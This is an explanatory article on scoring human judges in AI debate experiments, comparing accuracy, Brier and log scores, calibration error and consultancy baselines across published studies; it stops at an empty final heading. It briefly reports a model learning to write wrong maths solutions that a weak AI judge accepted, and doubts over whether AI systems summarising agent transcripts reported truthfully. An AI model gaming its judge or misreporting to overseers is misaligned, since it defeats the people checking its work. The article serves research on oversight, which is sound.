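# Accuracy or scored confidence: how to measure judges in AI debate experiments

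## What does a judge do in a debate experiment, and what can be recorded?

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, usually a person, decides which answer is right. Researchers test the idea by staging debates on questions whose answers they already know. They can record each judgment as right or wrong, or they can ask the judge for a probability, such as 80% for one answer, and score that. The choice affects how many judgments an experiment needs and how much to trust its result.

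### Why researchers test debate

Developers train AI assistants partly on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and training steers the model toward outputs that people would score highly. The method depends on people being able to tell good outputs from bad ones. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) addressed cases where people cannot do this, because the answer is too hard to understand without help or contains a flaw too subtle for a person to find. They proposed having a second AI system look for the flaw.

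In the version Irving and his co-authors proposed, two agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and each agent aims only to win. Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind, so the judge needs to follow only one line of argument rather than the whole subject. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and his co-authors regarded whether this is true in any particular setting as an empirical question. Their small experiment used an image classifier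 as the judge, so it did not test whether the claim holds for human judges.

The problem they had in mind has since arisen in practice. In 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a hack involving a swarm of AI agents. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the investigators had to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. METR gave much of the reading to other AI systems, and its staff were left with doubts about whether those systems had reported truthfully.

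Debate may help with training as well as checking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems while a weaker AI model judged its solutions. With no opponent, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Whether human judges also decide better after a debate is a separate question that needs experiments with people.

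### One trial from start to finish

A debate experiment needs a question with a known answer, debaters who can work the answer out and a judge who can't do so alone. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) met these requirements with a reading test on science fiction stories, which were about 27,700 characters long on average. Only the debaters can read the story, and because it is invented, general knowledge hardly helps the judge. Most of the debaters were people, many of them from the New York University debate team, who stood in for more capable future AI systems.

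The judge first reads the question and two possible answers, one correct and one incorrect, and then gives an opening credence. A credence is the probability that a judge reports for an answer. Judges have no evidence yet, so most start near 50%. In 91% of the debates that Michael and his co-authors collected, the opening credence was between 45% and 55%.

Both debaters then write an opening statement without seeing the other's. Each has 750 characters per turn, up to 250 of which may be quotations from the story. The software highlights genuine quotations, so the judge knows those words appear in the text. Everything else a debater writes could be false. The judge responds with questions or comments and an updated credence, and the debaters reply in turn. After each round the judge can stop or, for a small deduction from their score, ask for another. The judge's credence when they stop is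 their final credence, and it completes one trial, which is one final judgment by one judge on one question.

Other experiments change parts of this procedure. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters and fixed the length at three rounds. Some of their human judges questioned the debaters during the debate, while others only read a finished transcript. All gave their answers as confidences between 5% and 95%, so they could not report complete certainty.

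Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, did not hide a text from the judges. Two copies of a strong language model debated scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know well, and the judges were not experts. The debaters' advantage therefore came from greater capability, not from access to a hidden text. Judges chose between two statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after the debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also reports judgments and confidence from before and after debate, on claims about COVID-19.

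A confidence rating of this kind is not quite a credence. On the scale that Carro and her co-authors used, 0 means "not at all confident". A judge who has no idea which of two statements is true has a credence of 50% in each, but could reasonably give a rating of 0. Anyone who wants to treat such ratings as probabilities must first decide how to convert them.

### Consultancy, the usual comparison

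If judges pick the correct answer in 80% of debates, we still don't know whether the debating helped, because they might have done equally well after talking to one expert. Michael and his co-authors therefore added a comparison condition called consultancy, in which a single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The experimenters choose that answer at random, so the consultant argues for the wrong one about half the time.

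The consultant argues for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong answer in the other half. If the consultant were always right, a judge could get every question right by agreeing, and the experiment would not test whether the judge can recognise a false argument. With an even split, a judge who always agrees is right 50% of the time. Guessing in a debate also gives 50%, so the two conditions have the same baseline. The experimenters also doubled the consultant's character limits to keep the amount of reading comparable. Khan and his co-authors made the split exact by running every consultancy twice, once for each answer.

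Consultancy also represents a possible failure of RLHF, in which a person who can't tell true from false rewards whatever sounds true. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case variant and acknowledge that a model trained with RLHF may be right more than half the time. A consultant who misleads on half the questions tests a judge more harshly than most assistants would. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people's prior leanings affect their oversight of AI, notes that other researchers have criticized consultancy as a benchmark. A finding that debate beats consultancy may therefore not hold when debate is compared with an ordinary assistant.

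### What "correct" leaves out

In an invented trial, the hidden story is about a woman who tends a signal beacon on a remote moon, and the question is why she switches it off. Answer A, which is correct, is that she wants to hide from an approaching ship. Answer B is that she needs the power for heating. The judge starts at 50% for answer A, reads two rounds of argument and finishes at 80%.

A researcher who writes down only "correct" keeps one fact about this trial, which is that the judge finished on the right side of 50%. The distance from 50% is gone, and so is the starting point. Other judges could have reached the same entry, or just missed it, in very different ways:

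| Opening credence in A | Final credence in A | Entry in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | correct |
| 50% | 99% | correct |
| 50% | 51% | correct |
| 95% | 80% | correct |
| 50% | 49% | wrong |

If only correctness is recorded, the judge who finished at 51% is marked correct and the one at 49% incorrect, though their confidence in the true answer is almost the same. The judge at 51%, whom the debate barely moved, gets the same mark as the one at 99%. The judge who started at 95% is also marked correct, despite leaving the debate less sure of the truth, which ought to count against the debate.

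Some of the lost detail may not matter much, because people use numbers differently. Two equally convinced judges might report 80% and 65%, so recorded credences reflect these personal habits as well as how convinced the judges are. Nobody can tell from a single trial whether 80% was a sensible figure. That takes many trials, to see whether judges who report 80% are right about eight times in ten.

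Accuracy is the share of trials in which the judge favours the correct answer. A researcher can calculate it from the judges' final credences, given a rule for those who finish on exactly 50%, but cannot recover the credences from a record of right and wrong answers. Recording a credence takes a few seconds per trial, and deciding which measure to base the conclusion on is harder.

A debate experiment can give researchers many measures to choose from. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story. They recorded which suspect the judge chose, the judge's confidence on a seven-point scale, an optional written explanation, and whether the judge had noticed any slanted rhetoric. Before the experiment, they registered their plan, which named the choice of suspect as the primary outcome,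 the one measure that would test their main hypothesis.

### Chance in a comparison of two groups

If judges in an experiment are right in 80 of 100 debates and 70 of 100 consultancies, debate looks better by ten percentage points, but luck could have produced some or all of that gap.

This kind of luck is called sampling error. If judges are right 75% of the time in the long run, about 19 in 20 batches of 100 trials will contain between 67 and 83 correct judgments. Two batches run under identical conditions will differ by five percentage points or more nearly half the time.

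*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if every assumption behind the calculation were correct. Here the main assumption is that debate and consultancy are equally good, so any gap between them is due to luck. For 80 against 70, the usual test gives a p-value of about 0.10. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or lower, which takes a gap of roughly 12 points with groups of this size.

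A p-value is calculated by assuming that debate and consultancy are equally good, so a p-value of 0.10 does not mean that there is a 10% chance that debate is no better. Reading it that way is a very common mistake. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, including people with substantial statistical training.

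A false positive is a significant result where no real difference exists. If the two methods were equally good and many teams ran this experiment, about one team in twenty would get a false positive. That rate also depends on how the researchers behave. According to Greenland and colleagues, one assumption behind a p-value is that nobody chose to present it because of its size.

An experiment can also miss a real difference. Suppose that in the long run judges are right in 80% of debates and 70% of consultancies. An experiment with 100 trials of each has only a little more than a one-in-three chance of finding a significant difference, a probability called its power. Some teams that found no significant difference would probably conclude, wrongly, that debate has no effect. Raising the power to 80%, a common target and the one Carro and colleagues used to plan their study, would take about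 290 trials of each.

Trials with human judges are slow and expensive. Michael and his co-authors took from February to August 2023 to collect 413 debate and consultancy trials, and the human study by Khan and colleagues took more than a thousand hours of annotators' time. A measure that could detect the same difference with fewer trials would save a lot of work. The credence is the obvious candidate because it contains more information than the verdict, but it also reflects each judge's habits with numbers. Which of the two detects a real difference with fewer trials?

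Accuracy and credence-based scores also both have a best possible value, which limits how much improvement they can show. If judges are already right in 95% of consultancies, debate can raise their accuracy by at most five percentage points, however much it helps them. Which measure distorts a comparison more when results are close to its limits? A trial can also supply both a verdict and a credence, so a researcher can calculate the result both ways and then choose which to report. How does making that choice after seeing the data affect the one-in-twenty rate of false positives?

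## How do accuracy, the Brier score and the log score turn a judgment into a number?

All three measures start from p, the judge's final credence in the correct answer. A judge who finishes at 80% for the wrong answer therefore has a p of 0.2.

Accuracy gives a trial 1 if p is above 0.5 and 0 if p is below it. The Brier score is (1 − p)², the squared distance between the judge's credence in the truth and certainty. It runs from 0, which is perfect, to 1, so lower is better. The log score is log₂ p. A perfect judgment scores 0 and all others score below 0, so higher is better. An experiment's result is its average score over all trials.

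| p | Accuracy | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.0001 | −0.01 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | ½ | 0.25 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.81 | −3.32 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.98 | −6.64 |

The Brier and log scores penalize confident mistakes more than they reward confident correct answers. Compared with staying at 50%, a judge who reports 90% for one answer improves their Brier score by 0.24 if that answer is right and worsens it by 0.56 if it is wrong. The two scores differ most when p, the probability given to the correct answer, is near 0. Going from a p of 0.1 to 0.01 adds only 0.17 to the Brier score but doubles the log penalty. At a p of 0 the log score is minus infinity, and one such trial would make the experiment's average minus infinity. Capping the probability judges can report prevents this. With the 95% cap that Khan and his co-authors used, the worst possible log score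 is −4.32.

A judge who finishes on exactly 50% favours neither answer. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) divides the credit equally among tied answers, so with two answers the trial counts as half right, the same as the average result of tossing a coin. Counting ties as wrong would give a judge who always finished on 50% an accuracy of 0%, which is worse than guessing. Dropping tied trials can bias a comparison. If consultancy leaves more judges undecided than debate does, the researcher would discard trials in which consultancy failed to help.

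Published Brier scores come in two versions. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors for every possible outcome. With two possible answers the two errors are equal, so the score is double that of the version that counts only one, and it runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. Brier's example, a set of ten rain forecasts, scored 0.19 on the 0-to-2 scale, which is 0.095 on the 0-to-1 scale. Readers can tell the versions apart by the score for a constant 50% forecast, which is 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale and 0.5 on the 0-to-2 scale. Gneiting and Raftery also add up the squared errors, but they make the total negative so that higher is better.

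Papers also report log scores in different ways. Machine-learning papers often drop the minus sign and call the result log loss or cross-entropy. Many use natural logarithms, so a judge who always answers 50% scores −0.69 instead of the −1 given by base-2 logarithms. Michael and colleagues subtracted 0.05 from the log score for every extra round the judge asked for, so their published averages are somewhat lower than pure log scores.

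### Scores that reward an honest report

Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters could improve their ratings by "hedging", or choosing a forecast to suit the scoring system instead of saying what they expected. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to hedge. Statisticians now call a score proper if a person's expected score is best when they report their true credence, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery trace the idea back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, who also proposed the log score. Researchers were using proper scores in meteorology, economics and psychology by the 1970s, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

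With two answers, the proof for the Brier score takes a few lines. Suppose a judge believes that answer A is correct with probability q, and reports r. If A is correct, then p = r and the score is (1 − r)². If B is correct, then p = 1 − r and the score is r². The judge's expected score is therefore

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)².

The report r does not affect q(1 − q). The other term, (r − q)², is zero when r equals q and positive otherwise. A lower score is better, so the honest report, r = q, is the single best one.

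For the log score, the expected value is

q log₂ r + (1 − q) log₂(1 − r).

The slope of this expression in r is (q − r) / (r(1 − r) ln 2). The denominator is positive for any r between 0 and 1, so the expected score rises while r is below q and falls when r is above it, with its only peak at r = q. Michael and colleagues prove the same result for their version. Their penalty for extra rounds doesn't depend on the credence the judge reports, so it doesn't change which report is best.

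The following table gives the expected scores of a judge whose true credence in one answer is 70%. The last column is a linear score, which equals p.

| Reported credence | Accuracy | Brier score | Log score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.21 | −0.88 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.25 | −1.10 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.30 | −∞ | 0.70 |

A judge who is 70% confident in an answer gets the best expected Brier and log scores by reporting 70%. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because every report above 50% gets the same expected score. A judge scored on accuracy has no reason to exaggerate, but also no reason to consider whether 70% or 90% is the better estimate.

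The linear score is not proper. If a judge's true credence is 0.7 and it reports r, its expected reward is 0.3 + 0.4r, so it does best by reporting 100%. Gneiting and Raftery make the same point about forecasts of continuous quantities, where the linear score also has "intuitive appeal".

An incentive only works if judges know about it and care. Michael and colleagues paid their judges by the hour regardless of score, but ranked them on a leaderboard and asked them to maximize their average score. While a judge was choosing a credence, the screen showed the score they would get if either answer were correct. An improper score can mislead the researcher even if judges never see it. If two groups of judges know equally much, the group that exaggerates its confidence will get a higher linear score.

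In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues had judges call a claim true or false and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. They calculated "truth-aligned confidence", which they describe as confidence weighted by correctness. This probably means that a rating of 80 counts as +80 if the judge is right and −80 if the judge is wrong, though it could also mean 80 or 0. Both scores are linear in the rating, so a judge who thinks they are probably right does best by giving a rating of 100.

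Suppose that judges are right 70% of the time both before and after a debate, and that the debate raises their confidence from 60% to 90%. They have learned nothing and have become overconfident. On the plus-or-minus reading, their truth-aligned confidence rises from 24 to 36, while their Brier score worsens from 0.22 to 0.25. The gains that Rahman and colleagues report for debate are probably not of this kind, because accuracy also rose and the Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231. But truth-aligned confidence alone can't show how much of a change comes from knowledge and how much from boldness.

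### What a Brier score contains

A Brier score of 0.2 could come from a judge who is often wrong or from one who is usually right but overconfident. Murphy showed how to separate such causes in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). For debate judges, the forecast is the judge's confidence in the answer they favour, which lies between 50% and 100%, and the event is that this answer is correct. The Brier score then equals

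calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

To calculate calibration error, the researcher groups trials by stated confidence, squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these squares, weighting each group by its number of trials. Meteorologists call this term "reliability", although a lower value is better. Resolution is the same weighted average, but it uses the gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. It is high when judges are right much more often when they are confident. Uncertainty is overall accuracy multiplied by the overall error rate.

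Here is an invented dataset of 20 trials:

| Stated confidence | Trials | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| All | 20 | 14 | 70% |

Confidence is perfectly calibrated in the trials at 60% and ten points too high in those at 90%, so calibration error is half of 0.1², or 0.005. Each group's accuracy is ten points from the overall accuracy of 70%, so resolution is 0.1², or 0.01. Uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The sum is 0.005 − 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.205, which equals the average of the 20 individual Brier scores.

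Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a simpler way to get these numbers. The first step is to replace every stated confidence with the accuracy of its group, so 90% becomes 80% and 60% stays the same. The Brier score falls from 0.205 to 0.200, and this improvement of 0.005 is the calibration error. The second step is to replace every confidence with the overall accuracy, 70%. This gives a score of 0.210, which is the uncertainty. The resolution is the difference between 0.210 and 0.200.

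The log score can be broken down the same way. In the example, miscalibration worsens it by 0.032 and resolution improves it by 0.035, so the two effects almost cancel out. Resolution improved the Brier score by twice as much as miscalibration worsened it. The log score penalizes these judges more for their overconfidence, although both scores are proper and the data are identical.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor resolution. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistical correction can always improve calibration after the fact, but cannot improve resolution. If judges who say 90% are right 80% of the time, a researcher can read their 90% as 80%. No such adjustment helps if judges are equally confident when right and when wrong.

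The correction needs enough data, though. A judge whose true accuracy at that confidence is 90% would still get eight or fewer out of ten right about a quarter of the time, so the overconfidence in the example could easily be luck. Bröcker warns in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* that a decomposition calculated from a sample overestimates how much recalibration could achieve.

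In weather forecasting, the uncertainty term depends only on how often it rains, which no forecaster can change. For debate judges, it depends on their own accuracy and shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. A judge's Brier score can therefore improve without better calibration. Rahman and colleagues report final Brier scores of 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy, and interpret the difference of 0.104 as better calibration. Their judges were right in 70.1% of debates and 60.0% of consultancies. If their ratings are probabilities for the chosen answer, the uncertainty terms are 0.210 and 0.240, so 0.03 of the difference comes from accuracy alone. The remaining 0.074 comes from calibration and resolution together, and we can't separate the two using the Brier scores alone.

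### Expected calibration error

Many researchers report calibration separately, as the expected calibration error (ECE). *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives the usual method, which sorts the trials into bins by stated probability and compares the average prediction in each bin with how often the event happened. The ECE is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of trials in each bin. Murphy's term squares the gaps instead. For the 20 invented trials, the ECE is half of 0.1, or 0.05.

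A judge can get a low ECE without knowing anything. In a balanced experiment, a judge who ignores the debate and always reports 50% will be right half the time, and so will be perfectly calibrated. A judge who is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% is also perfectly calibrated. Forecasters call this reporting the base rate. Both judges have an ECE of zero and no resolution, so nobody can use their confidence to decide which verdicts need a second look. Brier warned in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show that forecasts are useful, and Bröcker repeats the point in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008).

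This happened in the experiment by Michael and colleagues. When they counted the judges' credences from every turn, debates between AI debaters had the lowest ECE of their four conditions. The judges in those debates seem to have looked well calibrated partly because they were undecided, as many of their credences were between 50% and 60%.

ECE is also biased upwards in small samples. A perfectly calibrated judge who reports 75% in 20 trials will be right in 15 on average, but may be right in 13 or 17 in any one experiment, and either result produces a gap of ten points. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions do not cancel. At around 75% confidence, this judge's expected ECE is about 0.076 with 20 trials per bin and still about 0.035 with 100. The bias is smaller at high confidence, about 0.036 for 20 trials at 95%, because results vary less there.

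The bias makes it risky to compare conditions of different sizes. Michael and colleagues found an ECE of 0.11 for final judgments in 154 human debates and 0.17 in 96 human consultancies, using bins ten points wide. If the trials had fallen evenly into the five bins between 50% and 100%, each bin would have held about 31 debates or 19 consultancies. With bins that small, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated judge at 75% confidence ECEs of about 0.06 and 0.08. The smaller sample could account for some of the difference, but probably not most of it. The researchers drew their calibration curves from the credences at every turn to get more data into each bin, but this helps less than the same number of independent data points would, because successive credences in one debate are closely related.

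Wider bins contain more trials, but they can hide errors. Suppose half the trials in a bin have a stated confidence of 71% and an accuracy of 79%, while the other half have a stated confidence of 79% and an accuracy of 71%. Both averages are 75%, so the bin shows no error, even though the judge is right more often when it is less confident. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) write in *V-ECE* that the binned estimate is biased upwards, depends on the choice of bins, and may not approach the true value as data accumulate.

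Better formulas can improve estimates of ECE only to a limited extent. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) explain in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate without assumptions about how accuracy varies with confidence, however many trials there are. This problem arises when stated probabilities can take any value in a range, because hardly any two trials then share the same one. It is less serious when judges answer in round numbers, because a researcher can collect many trials at exactly 70%.

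Chatterjee and Barber's alternative needs no bins. It sorts trials by stated probability, takes the error in each (1 or 0 for the outcome, minus the stated probability), and multiplies it by the error in the next trial. If forecasts near 80% are consistently too high, neighbouring errors tend to have the same sign and their products are positive on average. For a calibrated judge, the products average zero. Unlike binned ECE, this measure does not systematically overestimate miscalibration. Berta and colleagues fit a correction on one part of the data and measure how much it improves the score on the rest, which gives an estimate that tends to be too low.

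### When the more accurate judges get the worse score

Accuracy and the proper scores can rank two groups of judges in opposite orders. For example, judges of debates might be right 80% of the time and always report 95% confidence in the answer they favour, while judges of consultancies are right 78% of the time and always report 78%.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate: right 80%, report 95% | 0.80 | 0.183 | −0.92 |
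| Consultancy: right 78%, report 78% | 0.78 | 0.172 | −0.76 |

Debate has higher accuracy but worse Brier and log scores. In the decomposition, neither group has any resolution, because everyone in a group reports the same number. Debate has the lower uncertainty term, 0.160 against 0.172. But its judges are 15 points overconfident, which adds a calibration error of 0.0225 and outweighs that advantage.

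Which group is better depends on how the judgments are used. If someone acts on the verdict alone, the debate judges are better, because they make fewer mistakes. If someone relies on the stated confidence, for example by skipping further checks whenever a judge reports 95% or more, the debate judges are worse, because all of their errors would go unchecked. If a researcher has enough past data to know that these judges are right 80% of the time when they report 95%, the debate judges are better again, with a corrected Brier score of 0.160 and a corrected log score of −0.72.

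The two proper scores can also disagree. If the debate judges report 90% instead of 95%, their Brier score is 0.170, slightly better than the consultancy judges' 0.172, but their log score is −0.79, still worse than the consultancy judges' −0.76. A researcher using a proper score therefore has to say which one. The choice also affects how many trials an experiment needs.

### Turning a confidence rating into a probability

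These calculations assume that the judge reported a probability. A researcher who has only confidence ratings from 0 to 100 must convert them first, since a judge who is purely guessing may give a rating of 0.

The simplest conversion treats a rating of 60 as a 60% probability that the chosen answer is correct. This makes no sense for ratings below 50, because the judge would have chosen the answer they consider less likely. A second method stretches the scale, so that 0 becomes 50%, 60 becomes 80% and 100 stays at 100%. It assumes that judges use 0 for a pure guess and 100 for certainty, and space their ratings evenly in between.

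The choice of scale can reverse a conclusion. Suppose judges give a rating of 60 and are right 70% of the time. They are ten points underconfident if the rating is read directly as 60% confidence, but ten points overconfident if it is read on the stretched scale as 80%. The Brier score is 0.22 in both cases, so comparing Brier scores would not reveal the reversal.

Some of the judges in Rahman and colleagues' study did give low ratings. The study classed initial ratings between 0 and 40 as low confidence, on claims that could only be true or false. If those ratings were probabilities, the judges' initial answers should have been right less than 40% of the time. The rates at which these judges changed their minds imply that about 57% of the initial answers were right in the debate condition and 49% in consultancy. This is closer to the stretched scale, on which such ratings mean 50% to 70%.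 However, Rahman and colleagues compared ratings directly with accuracy in their calibration plots. Their finding that judges were overconfident at ratings above 80 holds on either scale, since stretching would turn a 90 into 95% and make the overconfidence larger. Their Brier scores are less reliable, because stretching would change the score of almost every trial.

A third option is to measure how often judges are right at each rating and use that frequency as the probability. This works even if judges space their ratings unevenly, but it assumes that a rating means the same thing across conditions and judges. If a 70 after a debate reflects stronger evidence than a 70 after a consultancy, using one conversion for both will hide part of the difference. Fitting a separate conversion for each condition avoids this, but it also removes any miscalibration, so the scores can no longer show which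 condition produces better-calibrated judges. In either case, researchers should fit the conversion on different trials from the ones they score, or the scores will look better than they should.

Researchers who want a Brier or log score can avoid these assumptions by asking judges for probabilities. Michael and colleagues had judges divide 100% between the two answers, for example 70% for A and 30% for B. A judge with no idea which answer is right can simply give each 50%.

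## What have experiments found when they recorded both?

In the experiments where human judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, their Brier or log scores were also better. Results differ more between the two kinds of measure on how large the benefit was, and on whether judges who heard only a consultant did better than guessing.

### An experiment where neither measure moved

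*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) tested whether a short written debate helps people answer questions from QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Michael et al. and Khan et al. later used the same set. Writers produced an argument for each of two answers, then a counter-argument to each. Judges read these alongside short extracts from the text, giving one judgment after the arguments and another after the counter-arguments. In the comparison condition, judges saw the extracts but no arguments. Judges in both conditions could also look at the full text, with a limit of five minutes per judgment.

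The judges answered on a slider with seven positions. The middle meant abstaining, and the three positions on each side stood for slight, moderate and complete confidence in that answer. Each question carried a bonus that depended on the slider position and on which answer was right. The researchers used two payment schemes:

| Slider position | First scheme: if right / if wrong | Second scheme: if right / if wrong |
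|---|---|---|
| Complete confidence | +$0.60 / −$0.60 | +$0.45 / −$0.55 |
| Moderate confidence | +$0.45 / −$0.30 | +$0.40 / −$0.33 |
| Slight confidence | +$0.30 / −$0.05 | +$0.35 / −$0.17 |
| Abstain | +$0.15 | +$0.20 |

These payments reward honesty only roughly. Under the first scheme, a judge earns most on average by abstaining when their credence in the more likely answer is below about 57%, and by choosing complete confidence when it is above about 67%. Judges at 70% and 99% should therefore both choose complete confidence, and the record will not show the difference.

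Parrish and colleagues introduced the second scheme because judges were reporting more confidence than expected. In a survey, several judges said they disliked looking indecisive or thought the task was to pick a side. Under the new payments, abstaining was the best choice for a judge who was up to about 71% confident in an answer, and reporting complete confidence was best only above about 81%. The same slider position therefore corresponded to different credences under the two schemes.

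After reading the counter-arguments, or the extracts alone, the judges answered as follows:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy without abstentions | Accuracy with abstentions as half right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scheme, no arguments | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81.0% | 78.7% |
| First scheme, arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 77.7% | 75.8% |
| Second scheme, no arguments | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83.0% | 76.5% |
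| Second scheme, arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 82.9% | 75.7% |

The arguments had no significant effect on either accuracy without abstentions or the slider positions. But with only sixteen judges, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Michael and colleagues suggest another explanation, that judges who can skim the text may learn more from it than from the arguments. In their own experiment, judges saw only the passages that the debaters quoted.

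The table also shows that results can depend on how undecided judges are counted. Among judges who saw no arguments, the second payment scheme raised accuracy from 81% to 83% if abstentions are left out, but lowered it from 79% to 77% if they count as half right and from 75% to 67% if they count as wrong. Parrish and colleagues found a significant effect of the payment scheme on accuracy only when they counted abstentions as wrong. Researchers who score credences don't have to make this choice, because a report of 50% has its own score.

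### Three experiments with a ten-point gap in accuracy

In three later experiments, judges were about ten percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The experiments differed in who debated, who judged and how the judges reported their confidence.

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team and six were members of the research team. Judges learned the correct answer after every trial, so they had a chance to adjust. The researchers also ran both conditions with GPT-4, a language model, in place of the human debaters and consultants. The last column below adds back 0.05 for every round, the most the penalty for extra rounds could have subtracted.

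| | Trials | Accuracy | Average rounds | Log score with penalty | ECE | Log score without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 | 0.11 | −0.76 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 | 0.17 | −0.95 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 | 0.16 | −1.01 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 | 0.17 | −1.04 |

Human debate and human consultancy differed significantly in accuracy (p = 0.04). The four conditions rank in the same order by accuracy and by log score, but the gaps between them differ. AI consultancy is closer to human debate in accuracy but closer to human consultancy in log score, because its judges were often right but did not assign their confidence well enough to score well.

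With GPT-4 as the speaker, debate did not help on either measure, and the small differences favoured consultancy. One reason is that GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right in 87% of the consultancies where it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% of those where it argued for the correct one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer persuaded the judge 40% of the time.

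Published log scores differ by 0.35 between the two human conditions, mostly because debate judges were more accurate. Accuracy accounts for about 0.2 of the difference, if we compare judges who are right 84% and 74% of the time and always report exactly those figures as their confidence. Debates were also 1.3 rounds shorter on average, which reduced their judges' penalties by about 0.065. The remaining difference, a little under 0.1, comes from better calibration and resolution.

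Khan and colleagues used language models for all their debaters and consultants. They began with 30 judges and kept 21, chosen for how well they agreed with one another and explained their answers. They did not select judges for accuracy, because that would have required knowing the correct answers. In the main test, these judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions without learning whether they were right. They reported their confidence in the chosen answer on a scale from 55% to 95%, so no judge could be undecided.

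The judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. The difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy had a p-value of 0.001 when judges read finished transcripts and 0.048 when they could question the speakers. Letting judges ask questions did not make them more accurate in debates.

Brier scores were also lower, and so better, after debate. Higher accuracy alone would lower the scores, though Khan and colleagues take the difference as a sign of better calibration. A perfectly calibrated judge who always reports 78% has a Brier score of 0.172, and one who always reports 88% has a score of 0.106. Their calibration plots show that judges of debates were underconfident. The 95% limit may have contributed, because a judge who is certain and always right will still look five points underconfident.

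In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues chose a subject that judges already had opinions about. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge 121 claims as true or false. The language model GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants, and cited sources. Each session had three rounds, in which judges could ask questions. Judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating before the session and again after the three rounds.

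| | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.335 |

The difference in final accuracy was significant (p < 0.01), although it was much larger among judges with mainstream views. Each judge completed several sessions, so the 448 sessions contain less information than judgments from 448 different people would. The same is true of the 953 judgments in Khan and colleagues' experiment, which came from 21 people.

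If the ratings are probabilities, the higher accuracy after debate explains only about 0.03 of the 0.104 difference in Brier score. The debate score is about what a judge would get by being right 70% of the time and always reporting 85% confidence, which is 15 points too high. The consultancy score is about what a judge would get by being right 60% of the time and always reporting 91%, which is 31 points too high.

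### Better than chance, but worse than always saying 50%

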